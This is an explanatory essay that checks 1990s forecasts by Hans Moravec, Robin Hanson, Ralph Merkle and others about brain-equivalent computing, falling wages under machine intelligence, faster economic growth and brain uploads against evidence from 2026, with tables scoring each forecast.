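# How 1990s forecasts of brain uploads, falling wages and faster growth have fared by 2026

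## The forecasts and how they can be scored

In the 1990s a handful of writers tried to work out what would happen to the economy if machines could do human work. Two of them made forecasts definite enough to check. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap in the 2020s. Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in artificial intelligence (AI) research before he turned to economics, studied what would happen once machines could replace workers, whether as AI written from scratch or as copies of human brains. He expected wages to climb for a long time and then collapse, and he thought the world economy might one day double in months or weeks.

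### Where the forecasts appeared

Most of this work came from a small group of transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to escape biological limits such as ageing and death. The philosopher Max More founded and edited their magazine, *Extropy*. It ran for 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, according to Reboil's wiki entry *Extropy*, and had several thousand subscribers, according to the essay *The Extropian Creed*. Many subscribers also argued with each other on an e-mail list, the Extropians list. The British newspaper The Observer (1995) described the group as a "loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

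Hanson (1994) set out his main argument about copied brains in *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, and thanked Moravec, among others, for comments on the draft. Moravec also wrote for the magazine, and the contents page of a 1993 issue lists his essay "Pigs in cyberspace" (Neural Archive, *Extropy n.2*).

The *Journal of Transhumanism*, an online journal later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, followed in 1998. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, advertised its first issue on 23 March in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), with the abstract of a single article, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). On 14 June, Bostrom's *Volume 2 of the JTH!* (1998) advertised the second volume with the abstract of Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). Reviewing was public and informal. In *Peer Commentary on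 Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson wrote that the article had made him consider becoming "much more hopeful about AI timescales", but complained that Moravec had not answered obvious objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed that it was a chapter from a popular book.

Hanson lists both his *Extropy* article and his journal paper in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. The list also includes his 1995 *Wired* piece proposing betting markets on scientific questions, so it is a little surprising that he attached so few probabilities to his own forecasts. The informality does help anyone checking them now, because mailing-list archives preserve dated posts showing what he predicted in June 1998 and what he had changed by September.

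### The basic concepts

An *upload* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would have to take a brain apart, record its small units (cells, synapses) and the connections between them, and run a model of the whole on a computer. This process is called brain emulation. Hanson compared it to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language of an old program can move it to a new machine without understanding how it works. His example was an uploaded contract lawyer, who would know contract law from the start because the original did, as would every copy of her. *Machine intelligence* is Hanson's wider term for any machine, upload or AI, that can take a human worker's place.

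A machine *complements* workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and *substitutes* for them when it does the job instead. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson repeated an example popular with robotics researchers, in which carriages made horses more useful before cars replaced them. Both effects can happen at once, because a computer that takes over one job can raise the value of related jobs.

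Growth rates are easier to picture as *doubling times*. A quantity growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in 0.693/g years. World product is the total value of the goods and services produced in the world in a year. It doubles in about 16 years at 4.3% annual growth, Hanson's figure for the economy without machine intelligence, and in about 18 months at 45%, his figure with it.

A *growth mode* is a long period, such as the farming era, in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimated that world product doubled about every 900 years during the farming era and about every 15 years in the late twentieth century.

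### What Moravec and Hanson predicted

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Scaling up from the retina, he put the human brain at 100 million MIPS and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He thought nobody would find it worthwhile to build a humanlike machine until it was cheaper than a person, and he put the threshold at roughly $1,000 for the computer that served as its brain. These hardware forecasts could come true even if he was wrong that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster computers. His dates for intelligence are looser. In the article he expected machines to overtake the last human skills within another half century, while in the peer commentary he talked of working patiently towards "AI around 2020".

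Hanson's 1994 article gives no date for uploads, so anyone who cites it as predicting them by a particular year has supplied that year. Hanson predicted that some people would become uploads if computers reached the power of the brain while human-level AI was still out of reach, and if neuroscientists could by then model small brain units and read them out of a real brain. If even a few uploads were willing to copy themselves, and no one stopped them by force, the copying would continue until pay in their trade fell close to the lowest wage that one of them would accept. Total wealth would still rise.

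The wage claim therefore depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. Hanson put this condition in his title, and he wrote that once AI became available at competitive cost, the "upload era" would be over and many of the consequences might no longer apply. He did not think workers would be safe if AI came first, and in a footnote he recommended the same precaution of owning assets and not relying on wages. But his argument about uploads rests on copying people, so evidence about AI and wages cannot settle it.

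Some readers took the article for advocacy. The bioethicist James Hughes called its world a "dismal, elitist utopia". In the exchange that followed in 2006, Hanson answered that he had mainly tried to forecast what would happen under the scenario, good and bad. He added that his main argument was that uploads would be much cheaper than human workers, not necessarily more able.

The June 1998 paper is the most sceptical of the set. Hanson used the supply of capital and the demand for it to examine what would make growth explosive. At low levels of demand, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and rates of return stay fairly flat. As saving nears its ceiling, returns can climb steeply, and growth with them. He inferred that one measure of saving had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and projected that it would reach roughly 100% near 2150. A single invention could bring that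 date forward only if it raised the return on the worst investment people still make, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Hanson thought it unlikely that one technology could do this quickly. Machine intelligence looks like a candidate, but he did not discuss it in this paper.

Hanson (1998) took it up three months later, on 30 September, when he announced a formal model to the list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. He soon changed "Assuming" in the title to "Given". In the later text, wages rise while computers do few jobs, because the machines mostly complement people, and then fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs. The one exception he allowed was that owners of capital might keep paying specifically for services only a human can provide. With parameters he called conservative, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. The model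 includes no dates. Machines spread as they get cheaper, and machine intelligence doesn't arrive on any particular day.

The abstract in the September post included only the fall in wages. The abstract of the later text also has a period of rising wages, which matters for scoring because it is the only part of the wage forecast that labour statistics can test while machines still do a minority of jobs.

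The last forecast changed the most. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted on 5 June, Hanson (1998) suggested that the economy might shift "within the next 50 years or so" to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the later machine-intelligence paper, he cited a median date of about 2025 and a doubling time of one to two years. In the revision of May 2000, he allowed a century and wrote of doubling in weeks, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote of doubling in days.

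Within about six months in 1998, the same economist gave three dates for the arrival of fast growth: near 2150, before about 2050, and around 2025. The forecasts use different methods and definitions of "fast", but he did not try to reconcile them in the machine-intelligence paper, which omits the capital paper from its references.

Hanson also used the forecasts to support one another. He defended his 45% growth rate against the charge that it was absurd by pointing to his own growth-mode projection, and remarked that 2025 was "coincidentally" also the date that Moravec's hardware trend gave. In the May 2000 revision, he cited the hardware trend and the growth model to make the projection seem less fantastic. The forecasts use different inputs (computer prices in one case, two million years of population estimates in another), so their agreement is some evidence for them, but much weaker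 evidence than agreement between forecasters who had not read each other.

| Forecast | Claim | Date or condition attached | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, March 1998 | Computers with the power of a human brain, 100 million MIPS, become cheap | In home computers before 2030; about $1,000 for a "brain" | Computer speeds and prices |
| Hanson, March 1994 | Wages fall to near the least that a willing upload accepts; total wealth rises | No date; uploads must come before human-level AI, and copying must go ahead | Brain research and AI systems, for the condition; after that, wages and wealth |
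| Hanson, June 1998 | The world economy enters a fast growth mode | Near 2150, if past trends continue | National accounts, saving, rates of return |
| Hanson, June 1998 | A single new technology is unlikely to bring fast growth quickly | Unless it improves almost all forms of capital | Growth after the spread of very general technologies |
| Hanson, September 1998 | Wages rise with the economy | While machines do a small share of jobs | Labour statistics |
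| Hanson, September 1998 | Wages fall as fast as computer prices; growth goes from 4.3% to about 45% a year | No date; machines must do most jobs, and people must not put a strong special value on human service | Labour statistics, national accounts |
| Hanson, June 1998 | World product doubles in between one month and four years | Within about 50 years | National accounts |
| Growth-mode projection, as Hanson cited it in September 1998 | World product doubles in one to two years | Median date about 2025 | National accounts |
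| Hanson, revision of May 2000 | World product doubles in weeks | Within a century, if a faster mode is possible and resembles past ones | National accounts |
| Hanson, abstract of December 2000 | World product doubles in days | Within a century | National accounts |

### The verdicts

Each forecast receives one of four verdicts. It is *borne out* if the event happened as described, by the stated date or under the stated condition. It is *refuted* if the date passed or the condition was met, but the event did not happen as described. It is marked *condition not met* if it depends on a condition that has not come about, and *date not yet reached* if its deadline is still ahead and the event has not yet occurred.

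A conditional forecast can't be scored as right or wrong until its condition is met. If the pay of contract lawyers halved or doubled in a world without uploads, something other than copied lawyers would have caused the change. It would neither strengthen nor weaken Hanson's 1994 argument, because he never said what lawyers would earn without uploads. If human-level AI arrives and becomes cheap before anyone can emulate a human brain, the 1994 wage forecast will probably never be tested.

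This rule could be too lenient on forecasters, so it should not apply equally to every "if". People can observe whether uploads come first separately from whether wages fall. But "if history is a guide", the phrase in Hanson's post of June 1998, is an assumption of his method, which can be tested only by waiting to see whether the forecast holds. The growth-mode projections therefore count as dated forecasts, despite their ifs. An author may also say how likely a condition is, and readers can judge that claim straight away. Hanson wrote of the upload scenario that "this one seems rather likely".

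A forecast that something will happen "before 2030" can come true early, but it cannot fail until 2030. A forecaster who names 2025 as the median date gives even odds that the event will come later, so if 2025 passes without the event, that counts against the date but only a little against the method behind it. The growth-mode papers of 2000 use a window of a hundred years, so they will be hard to refute within the lifetimes of most of their readers.

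Each version of a paper needs its own score because the same event can prove one version right and another wrong. If world product began to double every two years in 2045, the list post of June 1998 would be right about the speed and the May 2000 revision would be wrong. A shift in 2080 to doubling every two weeks would reverse that. If the versions were scored together, an admirer could pick the most accurate one and a critic the least accurate. Moravec's dates also moved. As Grace (2015) noted for the research project AI Impacts, he wrote in 2009 that computers would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the brain, that is, until between 2029 and 2039. A home computer that closed the gap in 2035 would fit that estimate but not his 1998 one.

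## Computing power and its price

Moravec based his hardware forecast on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did a similar job, so he could estimate how many computer instructions the retina's work would take. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each marking edges and movement in one small patch of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. Moravec estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives his figure for the whole brain of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

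Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at chess only, matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But the match adds very little support for the estimate, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Had the brain estimate been ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible.

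### Other estimates of the brain

Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom on brain emulation, commented on the article alongside Hanson in March 1998. He doubted that a flat, highly specialised tissue like the retina could represent the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex. He based his own estimate on about 100 million cortical columns, each a group of around 100 neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 nerve pulses a second per link and one instruction per pulse, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

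Sandberg also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This looks like a slip, because a smaller multiplier would mean the figure was too large. Moravec had himself used neuron counts in the 1980s and got a tenth of his later figure. He switched to volume because, he argued, evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He admitted that the retina might be more or less computationally dense than the rest of the brain.

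The two men were also measuring different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed by efficient programs that do the same job as assemblies of about a thousand neurons. His total works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he wrote was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His threshold therefore applies to AI, and an upload would need more computing power because it copies the mechanism as well as the result.

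In 1994, Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory for an upload, but only as a worked example to estimate how small and how hot an upload's body might be. Later figures are much higher. Grace collected estimates of 10¹⁶ calculations a second from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, depending on how much of the cell's chemistry the model has to include.

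### How Moravec's dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his expectations had changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations a second by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In 1974 Moravec thought an Apollo-scale project could reach 10¹² operations a second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

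By the end of the 1970s, Moravec had given up on the idea of an Apollo-style project and supposed instead that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that idea too. He first did the retina calculation then, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. For the 1998 work he switched from neuron counts to volume, which raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ operations a second, and he lowered the computer's assumed price to $1,000.

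Moravec's predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2000 and then to the 2020s, mostly because he gave up hope that anyone would pay for a big machine. The date barely changed in forecasts he made after the mid-1980s, even though his target became a hundred times harder to hit, with ten times the computing at a tenth of the price. He explained that computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s. A sceptic might find it suspicious that the faster fall in costs offset the harder target so closely. Still, he published the number of operations and the price each time, which is more than most forecasters of AI did, and both can be checked against computers on sale.

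### A graphics card in 2026

The most powerful part of a home computer is now its graphics card, which contains thousands of small processors working in parallel. Nvidia's top consumer card has 21,760 of them, running at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. In each cycle, a processor can multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as two floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). The card can therefore perform up to 105 trillion operations a second, in line with the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*.

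Whether the card reaches Moravec's threshold of 100 million MIPS depends on how floating-point operations are converted to instructions. The card does 105 million MIPS, just above the threshold, if each operation counts as one instruction, but only 52 million if a multiplication and an addition together count as one. Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, under which 100 million MIPS corresponds to only about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second, making the card three and a half times as fast as it needs to be. These differences do not matter much, because the retina argument was never good to better than a factor of ten.

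The gap between peak and actual speed matters more. Moravec took his MIPS from benchmark suites, which time real programs, whereas a graphics card's rating is a theoretical maximum. He had run into this gap himself in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop computer. A program that cannot be split into thousands of parallel pieces will likewise waste most of a graphics card's capacity. But finding edges in a million-pixel image, the task that defines Moravec's scale, splits up very well, so the comparison seems fair enough for that task.

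Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 discussion, asked why the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example of a specialised chip, but added that "the advantage may be fleeting". The advantage lasted, and because of it his forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 came true about five years early.

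Moravec thought a well-balanced computer needs about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he found the same ratio in the brain, whose 100 trillion synapses, at one byte each, hold 100 million megabytes. Hanson's figure of 10¹⁵ bits is nearly the same. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that, so Moravec would have called it badly unbalanced. The verdict on his forecast still stands, because his sentence about home computers is only about speed.

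### Does it cost $1,000?

The card went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so this was about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though a buyer still needed a computer to put the card in. If the price had stayed there, Moravec's forecast would have been almost exactly right.

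Prices have since risen. On 8 November 2026, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* gave a price of $7,679.80 for an RTX 5090 that was in stock. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported that the cheaper RTX 5080, with a list price of $999, had reached $2,000 by late October. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the cheapest available cards in ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months. At TechRadar's price, $1,000 of 1998 money buys about 27 trillion operations a second, which is too little even on Grace's generous conversion. Moravec's $1,000 "brain" is best rated *date not yet reached*, because his forecast has three more years to run and a list price at which shops have nothing to sell is poor evidence that it has already been met.

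The $1,000 threshold may also have been too low, if a humanlike machine only has to be cheaper than a person. Grace calculated that a $1,000 computer used 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour. A machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker would be worth buying at around $1 million, and hardware with the power Moravec thought necessary reached that price more than a decade before it reached $1,000. Grace estimated that 100 million MIPS cost about $3 an hour in 2015. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

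Nobody was in 2015, which is the best evidence in the hardware record that cheap computing was not sufficient on its own. It also makes the 2026 price rises matter much less. Over three years of 40-hour weeks, a $7,680 card costs $1.23 an hour. It draws 575 watts, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, which adds about nine cents an hour if electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Very few employers would be deterred by a total of about $1.32 an hour.

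The table applies the same arithmetic to the other estimates, counting one instruction as one floating-point operation.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | RTX 5090 cards needed | Cost at the 2025 launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1 | $2,000 |
| Hanson's assumption, 1994 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | $19,000 |
| Sandberg, 1998; Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 95 | $190,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 9,500 | $19 million |
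| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | 95 million | $190 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: cell metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 95 billion | $190 trillion |

These costs cover processing speed alone and assume 32-bit numbers. The card runs faster on less precise numbers. HMC Tech lists 838 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, which brings a single card close to Hanson's figure. It is not known whether a brain model could work at such low precision, and changing the number format makes little difference to the bottom two rows.

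### How fast prices fell

In his growth model, Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. Moravec was more optimistic. He estimated that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s, and he saw in his graph a hint of an even faster pace to come.

The computing speed that a dollar buys has instead doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics cards common in AI research, and every 2.95 years for the fastest cards of their day, according to *Trends in GPU price-performance* by the research group Epoch AI. A newer Epoch AI analysis covers the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending. It found that performance per dollar improved by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar hardly improved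 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

Both analyses use peak speeds, and the newer one values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to procure them, which makes the result look a little better. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that its version of the series leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Even so, Hanson's assumed doubling time of two years is well within the range of these estimates and has held up. The shop prices of 2026 are only weak evidence against it, because his model uses what computers cost to make (he calls his variable a price, then adds "really cost"), and much of the rise for home buyers looks like scarcity. His result does depend on the exact rate. With machine intelligence, his formula gives growth of 45% a year for a doubling time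 of two years, about 32% for 2.95 years and a little over 50% for 1.7 years.

Moravec's faster pace has proved wrong, but his date survived because "before 2030" left more than a decade of slack. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) notes that personal computers did a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. To reach 100 million MIPS, they had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would have happened in 2017. It took until January 2025, or about 17 months per doubling, and part of the gain came from counting the graphics card instead of the main processor. Moravec also expected components based on quantum interference to replace conventional transistors, but engineers reached 100 million MIPS with conventional ones.

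The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score, across five tests of mathematics, science and games, drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about 5-fold a year two years later. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a similar method and found a slower drop of 5- to 10-fold a year.

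Better chips explain only a small part of this. If hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, the rest of the 13-fold drop must come from better software, smaller models and companies undercutting each other. The economist Nils Lehr objected, in a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, that part of the fall could be subsidy, because investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. Another reader argued that the cost of finished work, including retries and human checking, would fall more slowly than the cost of exam answers. That seems right, and it matters for Hanson's model, where machines compete with people for whole jobs. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given performance halves about every three months. If even a fraction of that carries over to jobs, a halving time of two years was a very cautious assumption.

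### Processors or knowledge?

Trends in computing power help predict when AI will arrive only if computing power is what holds AI back. Moravec thought it was. His main evidence was that the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, even though computers improved enormously, because research budgets shrank as fast as prices. A research group might have had a $10 million supercomputer in the mid-1960s but only a $100,000 minicomputer by the early 1980s, and by the 1990s much of the work was done on personal computers. Once the machines could hardly get cheaper, computing power per researcher began to double every year, and robots that had struggled to cross a room started driving across the country.

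Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give the others supercomputers. He also objected that the successes Moravec listed, such as chess, vision and speech, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they saw them as limited by processor speed. Those researchers had picked problems where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge, meaning how much information about the world a program had been given, and faster chips would not obviously help with that.

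Moravec replied to the first point that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would bring a 100-fold gain, or about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by this logic, the move would still be worthwhile despite the cut. On the second point, Moravec thought McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most thought was unconscious and needed both huge computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec's claim about hardware also applied to collecting those terabytes. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that for now "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

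A few days later Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation would do 100 MIPS in year 1, the price of computing would halve every year, and human-level AI would need 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing for each | Human-level AI possible in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 a year | Year 20 |
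| 500 | Twice as much | Year 19 |
| 125 | Eight times as much | Year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million a year | Year 14 |

Each halving of the staff doubles the computing for those who remain, and so saves one year. Moravec divided only the computing budget among them. If the saved salaries were also spent on machines, the remaining ten people would gain roughly another year. The dates hold only if the smaller group can still make all the necessary discoveries, and he did not believe ten people could. He wrote that discovery depends partly on luck, and that luck depends on having enough lottery tickets.

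Hanson called this "the start of a model". It lacked a production function, which here means a rule for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers can run with given machines. Without one, the model cannot show which row of the table is best. He added that if crowding were no problem, the ideal plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The criticism is fair, because nothing in Moravec's four scenarios rules out that plan.

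### What happened after 2012

At first AI researchers kept working much as Moravec had described. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, on two consumer graphics cards. By the 2020s a few companies were buying computers on a scale that nobody in the 1998 discussion had considered. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while chip performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold.

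Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. After adjusting for inflation, that quarterly rate is about 100 times the yearly budget, including salaries, that Moravec's model gave the entire field. Some of the money pays for serving customers rather than research, so the comparison overstates how concentrated research computing is, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

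Moravec had considered a crash programme and dismissed it. When a reader, David Villa, asked why nobody would put $20 million into a supercomputer for AI, he answered that computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with money, so he was happy to wait. He did not expect spending itself to grow exponentially, though he came close once when he told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power of its researchers and speed up the work somewhat.

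His model also underestimated the benefit of concentrating computing power in one project. If prices halve every year, giving a project a hundred times as much computing power saves between six and seven years of waiting for prices to fall. With the slower halving time of 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured, it saves about 11 years.

The companies' budgets grew fast enough to pay for both machines and people. The model's trade-off between the two assumes a fixed budget, so it was never properly tested, and its verdict is *condition not met*. Moravec comes out ahead on the broader question. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of computing power "the key to AI progress", though it also names algorithms and data as crucial. Hanson's distinction between processors and knowledge has blurred. Knowledge was a bottleneck when people had to type it in, but developers now get most of a system's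 knowledge by training it on enormous collections of text, which is mostly a matter of processing.

In his 1998 article, Moravec expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to work through large sets of training data. The manufacturer would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. This forecast has aged very well, and something similar now happens with home computers. The best openly available models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced systems by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A card with roughly the speed Moravec estimated for the human brain can run such a model, but training it took a much larger machine.

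## Dates for brain emulation and the laboratory record

An upload needs a scan of the brain's structure, a model of how each small unit behaves, and a computer to run that model. Home computers have already reached the speed Moravec thought AI would need, but they can't run an upload until the scan and the model exist.

Hanson assumed all three in 1994, with the computer coming first. He referred readers to a 1989 report on the scan's feasibility by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

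Hanson argued only that a "good enough" model of the brain should exist. He reasoned that physics is local and finite and that brains keep working when slightly disturbed, so a model can get many details wrong and still behave like the person. He admitted that such a model "may be hard to find". The argument is reasonable, but it gives no basis for predicting when anyone will find the model, and the date of the whole scenario depends on that. He also set a fairly high standard, since he thought a model that left out something like the hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

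Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation, a distinction that helps in judging later claims. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, to a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

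### The dates people gave

The most careful early forecast was about scanning the brain. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle (1989) wrote that a complete analysis of the connections between the cells of a human brain was "only a few decades away". His first target was a cube of brain tissue 100 microns (a tenth of a millimetre) on a side, which he expected computers to analyse without human help in perhaps a decade. He estimated that analysing a whole human brain would cost less than a billion dollars within one to two decades, between 1999 and 2009.

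Merkle supported this with arithmetic. He calculated that a three-dimensional image of the brain would take about 10²² bits, too many to store. He therefore proposed analysing the images as they came off the microscope and keeping only a "stick figure" of each neuron. With 10¹⁵ synapses at 100 bits each, the stick figures would need 10¹⁷ bits, which would have fitted on optical tape costing less than $100 million in 1989. His figure for the raw images has held up very well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or about 2 × 10²² bits.

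He said much less about the model, because a proper treatment of function "would easily double the size of this paper". He suggested two ways to study function. Stains could mark the molecules that govern how a cell fires, and a synapse's appearance under the electron microscope could show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

Others were vaguer. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, called his proposals real possibilities "for the foreseeable future". Joe Strout, who ran a website on mind uploading and had put Hanson's article on the web in 1995, wrote in *Directions for the Future* (1997) that the technology was "(at least) many decades away". He predicted that the first creature uploaded would be an invertebrate such as a roundworm or a leech.

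On the Extropians list, in *Re: QUICKIE PREDICTION NEEDED*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) thought uploading would be possible by 2050 "given a Manhattan Project", though he expected other technologies to transform the world long before. Eight months later, in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) endorsed an estimate that, at current rates of progress, a Manhattan Project would upload one person in 2040. Leitl (1999), in *Re: Paths to Uploading*, wrote that uploading might become feasible "in a few decades", if at all. A message in the thread, to which Sandberg (1999) replied, had asked for scenarios with "No dates or predictions". Finney (1999) gave no date for uploads in his reply, and warned that fusion, AI and space colonisation had all been twenty years away since the 1950s.

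The only odds on uploading came from a small betting market. According to Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), members of this nanotechnology group put the chance of an upload before 2030 between 20% and 60%. The gathering added $1,300 to the whole market, so the range is weak evidence even of what the members believed.

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is harder to score. The New Atlantis, a magazine critical of uploading, summarised it as predicting that people would voluntarily merge with technology, leaving almost no ordinary humans by 2100. That is a date for the end of a long process, not for the first working upload. The essay *Racing Toward the Spike* gives a more specific guess of 2040 or 2050, on the assumption that uploading needs true AI and perhaps medical nanotechnology to scan the brain synapse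 by synapse.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap replaced earlier guesses with a list of levels of detail and the equipment each would need. They concluded that if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. In 2014 Sandberg built a forecasting model on the roadmap. It assumed that emulation would require enough computing power, a project with enough money to buy it, a scanner able to capture one human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working emulation. He treated each requirement as uncertain and arrived at a median date of about 2060, if emulation ever comes. Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he expected emulations within roughly a century.

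| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Fully automated analysis of a 100-micron cube | About 1999 | Refuted |
| Merkle, 1989 | Connections of a human brain for under $1 billion | 1999 to 2009 | Refuted |
| Hanson, 1994 | Uploads | None given | Condition not met |
| Strout, 1997 | Uploads | "Many decades" | Date not yet reached |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Uploading possible, given a Manhattan Project | 2050 | Date not yet reached |
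| Yudkowsky, 1999 | One person uploaded, given a Manhattan Project | 2040 | Date not yet reached |
| Foresight Institute, 2000 | An upload, at odds of 20–60% | Before 2030 | Date not yet reached |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation, if electrical models are enough | Before about 2050 | Date not yet reached |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation | Median about 2060 | Date not yet reached |
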